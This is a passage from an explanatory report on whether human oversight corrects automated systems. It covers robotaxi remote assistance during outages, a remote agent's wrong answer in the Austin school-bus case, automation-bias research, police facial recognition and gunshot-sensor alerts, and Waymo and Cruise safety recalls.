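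Police reported no injuries and a suspected "system failure", but the cause remains uncertain. Many people in the industry suspect that the cars lost contact with Baidu's computers and stopped as a precaution. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, presents this explanation as fact but names no official source. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested a fault in cloud communication or a software flaw as possible causes. The agent's remark about the network fits the first, but customer-service staff may not know what has gone wrong. As of early September, Baidu hadn't published a cause.

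The authorities reacted much more strongly than California had. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, called in officials from cities with robotaxis and demanded a full safety review. China stopped issuing new permits in April, which kept companies from adding vehicles, starting trials or moving into new cities, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026). The review ended in late June, and China had begun issuing permits again by late July, as The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports. By early August people could again hail Apollo Go cars in three districts of Wuhan.

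The halt affected every company, including those whose cars hadn't stopped. That is defensible if rivals might share the same weakness, and pausing growth is far less disruptive than taking running services off the road. But because nobody has published the cause, other companies and foreign regulators can't use the review to check their own systems.

### Too many requests or no link at all

Most of the Waymo cars that stopped in San Francisco could still reach the company, but its staff couldn't keep up. The cars in Wuhan are suspected to have lost their link, and if so, they couldn't have reached anyone, however many people were on duty.

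| | Too many requests | Lost link |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | Questions arrive faster than staff can answer | Questions or answers don't get through |
| Do more agents help? | Yes, if they are trained and can start at once | No |
| What else helps | Fewer questions, a better order for answering them | A second mobile network, backup servers |
| Example | San Francisco, by Waymo's account | Possibly Wuhan |

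A company that pays for standby agents could still lose the data centre that connects them to the cars. A serious earthquake could increase demand for agents by putting out the traffic lights, and at the same time disconnect them from the cars by overloading the mobile networks. SFMTA worries about this in particular, because ruptured gas pipes can start fires and the streets then have to carry fire engines and people trying to leave.

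The car can't distinguish between the two problems, though, because its request for help gets no reply in either case. It therefore needs a single plan for both, which is to get out of the way without help. China's draft national standard for automated driving takes this approach. According to 凤凰网, the draft requires the vehicle's own system to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and the manufacturer may not leave the problem to remote staff.

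### How much a slow link matters

Even a working link delays every message slightly. The table gives the one-way latencies that Markey's office obtained from the companies and published. The last column shows how far a car moving at 50 km/h travels between sending a picture and receiving a command, not counting the time the remote worker takes to think. Where a company gave a single figure, the calculation uses it for both directions.

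| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case | Distance in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms (median) | Not given | 4 m |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not given | 7 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms | 3 to 4 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | 6 m |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | Not given | 5 m |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | Unknown |
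| Aurora, Tesla | Not given | Not given | Unknown |

These delays are a serious problem for someone who steers the car remotely. With a round trip of half a second at 50 km/h, the car travels seven metres before a remote driver sees the effect of turning the wheel. A driver who sees no response tends to turn the wheel further, and then to correct too far the other way. Tesla, whose staff may drive a vehicle directly, is one of the two companies that gave no latency figures.

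A half-second delay usually matters much less for advice. If an agent tells a waiting car that the left lane is closed, the lane will still be closed when the answer arrives. Some answers go out of date quickly, such as whether a light is green or a school bus has its stop sign out. But most of the delay in getting advice comes from the queue and the time a person needs to understand the scene. In a two-minute stoppage, a half-second round trip accounts for 0.4% of the time.

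At the March hearing, Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, was incredulous that San Francisco might depend on operators in the Philippines in an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the blackout. He is probably right about latency, since moving them to the United States would save about a fifth of a second per exchange. But Mahmood was also asking about the number of operators. Jain said Waymo can increase the supply when demand rises, which is hard to reconcile with a 53-minute phone call.

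### Would fewer requests solve the problem?

The industry can reply that better software will need human help less often, so a small staff will be able to serve an ever larger fleet. This is probably true on ordinary days. If requests per mile fall by 90%, the same agents can serve ten times as many cars with the same wait times.

The trouble is that Erlang's method, and any staffing plan that relies on averages, assumes that cars get confused independently of each other. A blackout, a firework crowd or a bad software update can confuse hundreds at once. The requests per mile on a normal day then hardly matter. If N cars each send one request at the same moment, the time to answer all of them is

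T = N × h / n.

If all 829 cars in the San Francisco outage area asked for help at once, and 70 agents with nothing else to do took one minute per answer, the last car would wait about 12 minutes. Suppose the software then improved tenfold, and the company used the improvement to run ten times as many cars with the same staff. Nobody would notice a difference on an ordinary day, but in the next blackout 8,290 cars would ask for help at once, and the last would wait almost two hours.

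Companies have some good ways to handle a surge in requests. They can eliminate the type of request that caused the last jam, as Waymo did for dark traffic lights. They can share agents between cities, so that people who normally help cars in Phoenix can take requests during a blackout in San Francisco. They can also keep people on standby, but answering 829 simultaneous requests within two minutes would take about 415 agents, whom a company would have to train and pay all year to cover a few bad evenings. If a software fault stops cars in every city at once, sharing agents doesn't help, and companies can't eliminate in advance the requests caused by an event nobody has thought of.

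Staff can also reduce the number of cars on the road before the queue grows too long. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service at 5:55 p.m., more than three and a half hours after firefighters reached the substation. Complaints peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., when the cars already on the street were still in the way. An operations manager who paused service at 3 p.m. might have done more good than dozens of extra agents. A rule that automatically paused new trips once waits passed a minute or two would be more reliable, though it would strand some passengers who could have had a safe ride.

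The most important question is what a car does while it waits for remote staff to answer. A car parked at the kerb can wait an hour without hurting anyone, but one stopped in a traffic lane becomes a problem within a minute or two. Smith has argued for years that the SAE standard should set a floor for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He also argues that a system that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver wouldn't, may belong at Level 3 instead of Level 4. Pulling over can be impossible in a full street, but regulators could test whether cars can do it before they let a fleet grow. They could have a company cut the link to 50 of its cars on a quiet night and count how many are still blocking a lane five minutes later.

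## Do people's checks correct the machine's decisions?

### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers had to stop and wait. A Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside was coming the other way. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the investigators' preliminary account, gives this sequence:

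1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it.

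In this case, the answer from a human check turned the Waymo's correct decision into a traffic violation, though there was no crash.

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned had claimed that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi wouldn't act on guidance "that conflicts with reality", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The vehicle in Austin did follow such guidance, but one case doesn't show how often vehicles reject bad advice. Bus cameras film cars that wrongly drive on, but nobody has anything to report when a car ignores a wrong answer and stays put. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many answers their vehicles reject.

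The NTSB hasn't explained why the agent answered "No". Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence. A missing licence seems an unlikely explanation, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo's practice of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff abroad. The office also asks whether a slow connection delivered an old picture. That seems unlikely too, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off, so a slightly old picture would have shown much the same scene. The wording of the question may have mattered more. It combines two questions, so an agent could answer "No" because the vehicle didn't look like a school bus or because its signals didn't look active.

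The other cars may also have misled the software, the agent or both. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, though the NTSB's account gives no reason for the question. Human drivers made the same mistake, as five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles.

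Wrongly telling the Waymo that the bus's signals were off could have led to a child's death, while wrongly saying they were on would have delayed the car by a minute. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cars asked agents about 1,000 buses a week with their signals on, and the agents answered correctly 99% of the time. Ten cars a week would then drive past children getting on or off a bus. Waymo could require two agents to confirm independently that the signals are off, or have the car wait until the stop arms fold in.

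The NTSB added another incident to its open investigation, this one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). CBS News reported in January that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, so the findings may not come before early 2027. They may not attribute most of the incidents to remote staff, since NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that made stopped cars start moving too early.

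### How often people accept a wrong answer

Waymo's agent gave a wrong answer to an open question. Police officers and officials more often have to judge an answer a machine has already given, a task psychologists have studied for decades.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several gauges to watch. Half of them also had a computer aid that pointed out problems. The researchers told them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem that the gauges showed, students with the aid noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

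Professionals follow wrong suggestions from machines too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% and 46% of the time. Experience helped a lot, but wrong suggestions still led the very experienced radiologists to the wrong answer more than half the time.

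Newer AI and more training haven't removed the problem. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had completed a course on using AI worked through six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice. The effect is smaller than in the X-ray study, partly because the 73% also includes the three cases with correct advice.

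Comparing faces is hard even without a misleading score. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, David White and colleagues (2015) tested people on the lists of possible matches that face recognition software produces for passport applications. The participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the software every day did no better than students, but specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better. Months of practice may therefore not be enough to make an officer good at this, perhaps because officers rarely find out which of their decisions were mistakes.

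Researchers have also tried to reduce automation bias, with mixed results:

- **Warning people about it.** In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias made students less likely to follow wrong recommendations. It didn't make them better at noticing problems the computer had missed.
- **Adding a second person.** In the same experiment, pairs made as many of these errors as people working alone. This is a bad sign for two-person checks in which both people look at the same screen.
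- **Making people decide first.** Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made 199 participants think before they relied on the AI, for example by giving their own answer first. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than participants who simply got the AI's answer with an explanation. They also liked these designs least, so an employer might be tempted to remove them.
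- **Explaining the algorithm.** An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article gives no error rates, so it's hard to know how strong this result is.

The bias can increase when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an online labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. A police form that takes one click to confirm a match and five minutes to reject it could have the same effect. In the same study, participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than enthusiasts did.

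In all of these experiments, people saw far more wrong outputs than most real systems produce, and missing one harmed nobody. Real officers may take more care because more is at stake, but they also have less reason to expect an error. I don't think we can apply a figure such as 65% to officers in a police van. We can still apply the broader finding that people often follow a wrong output even when the evidence against it is in front of them.

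### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues from such evidence that laws rely too heavily on human checks. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without human involvement, some stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, and some require the human's contribution to be "meaningful".

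He finds two flaws in these policies. People mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable because a person is supposedly there to catch the errors.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show with evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan before the system starts. The Parliament Magazine article similarly proposes that the EU require randomised trials of human oversight for high-risk systems, and that nobody use a system whose biases the overseers can't correct.

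Even a weak check can help, and Skitka's students still refused about a third of the wrong recommendations. But like a driver who grabs the wheel for no reason, a reviewer can also add errors, by rejecting correct outputs. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *k* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

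w × c > (1 − w) × k.

It is much harder for a reviewer to improve on a good system than on a bad one. Suppose the reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer reduces the total number of errors only by wrongly changing fewer than about 0.4% of the correct outputs, or one in 250. If 20% are wrong, the reviewer can wrongly change up to 10% of the correct outputs without increasing the total.

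This inequality treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. An officer who wrongly rejects a face match lets a wanted shoplifter go, while one who wrongly accepts a match causes the police to stop an innocent person. A city can reasonably prefer missing several shoplifters to stopping one innocent person. The first flaw Green identifies is therefore a stronger objection to checks meant only to improve accuracy than to checks meant to protect people from being stopped or searched. The second flaw applies to both, since a city that has never measured *c* or *k* doesn't know how much protection it is promising.

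### What share of face matches is wrong?

In the earlier example of a police camera, about ten of 14 alerts were wrong. The share gets worse as wanted people become rarer. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 faces, only ten of those people are on the list, and the software finds nine of them. With the same rate of one false alert for every 1,000 other faces, it sends about 100 false alerts and nine correct ones. (These numbers are invented too.) In general, the share of alerts that are correct is

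r = L × s / (L × s + (P − L) × f),

where P is the number of faces, L the number of people among them who are on the list, s the share of those people that the software finds, and f the rate of false alerts among everyone else. Here r is 9/109, or about 8%. An officer who knew this would expect each alert to be wrong and would look for a reason to believe it.

London's Metropolitan Police had a similar problem in 2020, when 87.5% of its live facial recognition alerts were false. By 2025 the figure was 0.56%, according to South West Londoner. The force reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025, or about one per 300,000 faces. At that rate, the invented example would produce nine correct alerts and, on average, a third of a false one, so r would be 96%.

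The published figures from British police now look like this:

| Force and period | Faces scanned | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 10 |
| Met, fixed cameras in Croydon | 470,000 | 1 |
| Greater Manchester Police, up to August 2026 | Over 1 million | 1 |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 |

The Croydon figures come from Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*, and the Manchester figures come from its *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026).

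The last row describes a failure, even though all four rows look excellent. The trial at London railway stations produced a single alert in six months, and that alert was wrong. The trial cost more than £320,000, took nearly 100 hours of police time and led to no arrests, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. False alerts per face were no more common there than in the Met's deployments, but the software didn't find anyone on the list. A police force that quotes only false alerts per face, such as the Met's 0.0003%, therefore leaves out how many alerts are correct, which is what an officer most needs to know.

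The latest annual totals for faces scanned by the Met differ. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave figures of more than three million faces and 12 false alerts for "last year". Biometric Update's article on the rail trial reports 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests. The two sources may cover different twelve-month periods.

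According to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), the first four deployments of January scanned about 61,000 faces against a watchlist of about 16,800 people. They produced 33 alerts, none of which the Met recorded as false, and 15 arrests. In another 14 cases the police took no action. The officer's decision therefore has value even when the software has identified the right person, because a correct match doesn't always require police action.

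### What officers did with the false matches

The Met's ten false alerts are also a small test of the human check. Officers never stopped four of the ten people and spoke briefly to the other six, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, which reports the Met's own account. Nobody was arrested because of a false match. Comparing the pictures therefore seems to have prevented at most four of ten wrongful stops, and talking to people seems to have prevented the other six from being arrested. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they suggest that talking to people is a better check than comparing pictures.

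Talking to the person who was flagged doesn't always correct a false facial recognition match. Officers from London's Metropolitan Police held Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for 30 minutes after a false match, although he showed them several identity documents. They asked to scan his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. Thompson took the force to the High Court and lost. The court ruled that the force's use of facial recognition is lawful, which is a separate question from whether the officers weighed the evidence well.

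Better software may make cases like his harder to avoid. If 0.56% of alerts are false, an officer sees about one false alert in every 180. After 179 correct matches, a man who insists he isn't the person on the list sounds as if he is just trying to avoid arrest. Officers then need to treat documents as real evidence, because they can't rely on their own doubts about the machine to catch the error.

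Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the Met called this a very small sample and said the imbalance wasn't statistically significant. That depends on the comparison. Even if half of the people who walked past the cameras had been black, eight or more of the ten would be black by chance only about 5% of the time, and less often if the share were smaller. The Met may instead have compared the figure with the make-up of its watchlist. It should publish the calculation, because a reviewer can't correct for a bias that the force hasn't measured.

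The British data regulator's recent audit of the Met also found that officers didn't get refresher training in live facial recognition and that the force didn't officially record who had completed the training, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The regulator still rated the force "reasonable" overall.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

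Police records support only a small share of alerts from gunshot sensors. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. A human reviewer at ShotSpotter, the company that ran the sensors, had confirmed each one as probable gunfire. The police recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9%. New York City's comptroller (2024) found that police there responded to 940 alerts in June 2023 and confirmed 122 of them as shootings, or 13%. They judged 5% unfounded and couldn't confirm the other 82%.

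An alert that police can't confirm isn't necessarily false. Somebody may have fired into the air, picked up the casings and left before the police arrived. The company, now called SoundThinking, claims an accuracy of 97%, but that figure depends on police departments reporting its mistakes, and an officer who finds an empty street has no clear mistake to report. The true share of alerts that are gunshots is probably between the share police confirm and 97%. A city could find it by firing test shots and setting off fireworks without telling the reviewers when.

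The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the company's reviewers reversed the software's classification about 10% of the time. The reviewers were therefore exercising judgment, but a reversal improves the result only if the reviewer is right. In a Chicago murder case, defence lawyers said that the software had classified a sound as a firework and a reviewer had changed the classification to a gunshot. The defendant, Michael Williams, spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors asked the judge to dismiss the case for lack of evidence. The company denied altering its findings to help the police. The reviewer had only a recording to go on, and a second opinion about the same recording adds little when the recording is ambiguous.

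The alerts also affected how officers saw whole neighbourhoods. Chicago's inspector general found that some officers gave frequent alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. In those cases, a reviewer's repeated mistakes could contribute to stops and searches of people who had nothing to do with any of the sounds.

### Two number-plate stops

In March 2009, a camera on a San Francisco patrol car misread a 3 as a 7 on a woman's license plate and matched her car to a stolen truck. The photograph was dark and blurry. The officers in the patrol car were busy with an arrest, so they radioed in the number the software had produced, and a dispatcher confirmed that a vehicle with that number was stolen. A sergeant then spotted the woman's car and stopped it without reading the whole plate himself. Officers pointed guns at her and handcuffed her.

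The first officers, the sergeant and the dispatcher each had a chance to check the match. The officers could reasonably expect the sergeant to read the plate, and the sergeant could reasonably think they had already read it. The dispatcher looked up the number correctly, but it was the wrong number. The stolen vehicle was a grey truck and the woman was driving a dark red Lexus, so comparing her car with the description should have been enough to reveal the mistake. A federal appeals court let her lawsuit go ahead in 2014, and the city later settled for $495,000.

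Police in Aurora, Colorado, made a similar mistake in August 2020, even though the camera had read the plate correctly. They stopped a woman with four girls in her SUV, made the children lie face down on the ground and handcuffed some of them. The SUV's plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. In 2024, the city agreed to pay $1.9 million. Police can't always delay stopping a moving car, but checking whether the type of vehicle matches the record takes a few seconds.

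### The weapon alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, with an empty crisp packet. Software from the company Omnilert, which looks for guns in the images from the school's cameras, flagged him. According to the company's statements and the principal's letter to families, several people then dealt with the alert:

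1. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district's safety team.
2. The safety team decided that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert.
3. The principal, who hadn't realised that the team had cancelled it, reported the matter to the school's police officer.
4. That officer called the local precinct for support.
5. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found nothing.

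The human check at step 2 worked, but police still pointed guns at a boy who had been eating crisps. The safety team had the authority to cancel the alert in the system, but the alert had already reached someone who could call the police on her own, and nobody had to confirm the cancellation with her. Omnilert said that its system had worked as intended. The arrangement as a whole can't have done so, even if the software may have.

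The district could have sent the alert to the principal only after the safety team had confirmed it. That would have delayed the response to a real gunman, perhaps by a minute. Alternatively, the police dispatcher could have asked the safety team for the current status while the cars were on their way, before officers drew their guns.

### Where the check works

One of the best examples of successful review comes from child protection. Staff at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the system to show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the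 fault and needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation.

The staff had information that didn't depend on the score. They had heard the caller describe the child's situation and could look up the family's records. By contrast, ShotSpotter's reviewers had the same sound as the software. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* (2023) describes an intermediate case from an English local authority. Software analysed social workers' notes to predict which older people might fall, and the project team considered having a practitioner reread the notes of everyone the software selected. That might catch a sentence the software had misunderstood, but not a mistake in the notes themselves. Staff also phoned each person to ask about their situation, which could reveal either kind of error.

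Independent information is of little use without time to consider it, and the number of alerts largely determines how much time there is. Chicago's police received about 97 gunshot alerts a day during the period that the inspector general studied. The Met's van in Ilford, on the busiest of its first four deployments of 2026, sent 12 alerts in six hours, few enough for officers to look at each face properly. If the Met lowered its threshold to catch more people, the same officers might no longer have time to do so.

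Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the machine without suffering for it. The Allegheny staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed extra approval, so a small obstacle doesn't always stop people who have good evidence. A school principal has a much stronger reason not to ignore a weapon alert, because children may die if she is wrong and everyone will know she was warned, whereas she can defend an unnecessary call to the police as being careful. Telling her to use her judgment won't change that, but the district could make the safety team's decision binding on her, so that she isn't personally taking a risk when the team dismisses an alert and she does nothing.

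Most police forces could measure whether their checks meet these conditions. They would need to record what the officer thought before seeing the score, whether the officer accepted the match, how long that decision took and who the person turned out to be. The Met already publishes the number of alerts, arrests and false matches for each deployment. It could also publish how many alerts officers rejected from the pictures alone. Specialist facial examiners could review a sample of those rejections before the force deletes the images, to estimate how many were mistakes.

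## Can limits set in advance cover what happens on the street?

An officer with a face match can look at the man in front of her and realise that the software is wrong. Engineers who write a rule for a vehicle cannot check it this way, because they have to foresee months ahead where it will apply. Waymo's recalls are a good test of how well engineers can do this. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report it to NHTSA, even if the remedy is a remote software update. The reports cover what the software did, when the company found out and when it fixed the problem.

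### The Cruise car that pulled over

A robotaxi's planned response did serious harm in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off again to pull over, as planned, and dragged the woman underneath it about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

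Cruise had programmed the car to get out of traffic after some kinds of collision. Cruise told NHTSA that the software had misclassified the impact as one on the side of the car, after which the car was programmed to pull over. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view until the car finally stopped, but the software never correctly identified or tracked her. The human driver who hit her first fled, but in Exponent's view, an attentive person would have known that the Cruise car had hit something and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

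Pulling over is usually right, and San Francisco's firefighters would have been glad if more Waymos had done it during the blackout. The rule to pull over needed an exception for a person under the car, but the exception would have helped only if the software had detected her. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. It estimated that such a collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles, so the company was unlikely to find the fault by counting crashes.

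### School buses

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. With this version, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA.

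Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, about a week after most of the fleet got the software. That day, a Waymo in Atlanta drove round the front of a school bus while students were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of a Waymo doing this, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The broadcast led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA knew of only one incident but reasoned that there had probably been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

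Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 cars had new software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. That was fast for the car industry, but police had issued 12 citations by then, and the cars kept passing school buses after the update. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November, five of them after Waymo had assured it that the updates were in place. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's bus-mounted cameras had recorded 23 by January. The case in which a remote agent gave the wrong answer was one of the later ones.

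In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. This is fairly encouraging, but a violation can lead to a citation only if a camera records it or a police officer sees it.

Waymo could have used a simpler limit while it worked on the software. School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked it not to drive at pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November 2025, NHTSA official Topka asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The Austin district was still asking in January. Waymo would have lost some rides by staying off the road for a few hours on school days, but the limit would have worked even if nobody had yet found the cause.

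### Flooded roads and freeway work zones

Waymo set a simple limit after a flood. On 20 April 2026, one of its cars, with nobody on board, came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected that the road might be impassable and slowed the car, but still drove it into the water. That day, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive in bad weather and changed their maps, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). It later recalled 3,791 cars, but was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

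Waymo's restrictions covered faster roads with a high risk of flooding. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo may have drawn its first limits too narrowly, but reacting to one flood by closing every low-lying street whenever it rains would leave little of the service running.

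Freeway work zones have been harder to fix. The chronology comes from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026):

1. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April.
2. On 20 April, a safety committee at Waymo began to review these events. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its handling of planned closures.
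3. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.
4. The next day, Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
5. It began updating the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

In the Bay Area, the software had either failed to recognise the work zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo's staff reviewed the events. Elliot Slade, a passenger that May, said his car sped up past construction signs and lights while police chased it (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

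The new software was meant to recognise work zones better and to slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered a work zone. The June recall covered 3,871 cars.

### The November incidents

Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. On 5 November, three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

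California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway rides in every other market the same day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises the later recall filing, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. In May, Waymo had pulled back from freeways the day after seven cars made the same mistake. This time its cars stayed on freeways for six days after the Burlingame incident, and the last three incidents happened during that period.

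On 20 November, Waymo announced two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy. The other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. On 8 May, a Waymo had stopped at a police officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the Waymo moved forward and collided with another car. This seems to be the Austin crash described in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which happened at 8 mph with no reported injuries. Waymo finished updating its cars for the second recall on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

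| Fault | How it came to light | Time from the first known case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring, television, bus cameras | 8 weeks to update every car | More violations afterwards |
| Driving into flooded roads | One car in deep water | Same day for limits on driving | Service pauses in May, no permanent fix when Waymo filed |
| Entering freeway work zones | Waymo's reviews, passengers, police | 11 weeks to update every car | More incursions from October |
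| Entering closed freeway lanes, autumn | Waymo's reports, highway patrol, video | 6 weeks to leave freeways | No remedy by 20 November |
| Moving off when an officer is hidden from view | A crash | 26 weeks to update every car | Too early to judge |

### When two sensible rules conflict

These failures came from putting two sensible aims in the wrong order, not from a missing rule. Waymo's cars already stopped for school buses and had instructions to avoid construction. But the software prioritized keeping out of a bus's way over staying still for it, and sometimes prioritized avoiding another hazard over staying out of a work zone. Cruise's car prioritized clearing the lane over staying where it was.

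Such conflicts are hard to find in advance because there are so many combinations. A system with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict, so 100 rules make 4,950 pairs. Waymo's software has learned much of its behaviour from data, so engineers can't list every rule it in effect follows. The school-bus fault appeared when they changed a different part of the system, which predicts other road users' movements.

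Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* Human Instructions, objects more broadly that driving is a social activity in which people constantly improvise. In a traffic break, for example, highway patrol officers slow traffic by weaving across all the lanes with their lights flashing. Hogan was confused when he first saw one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car because that was common sense.

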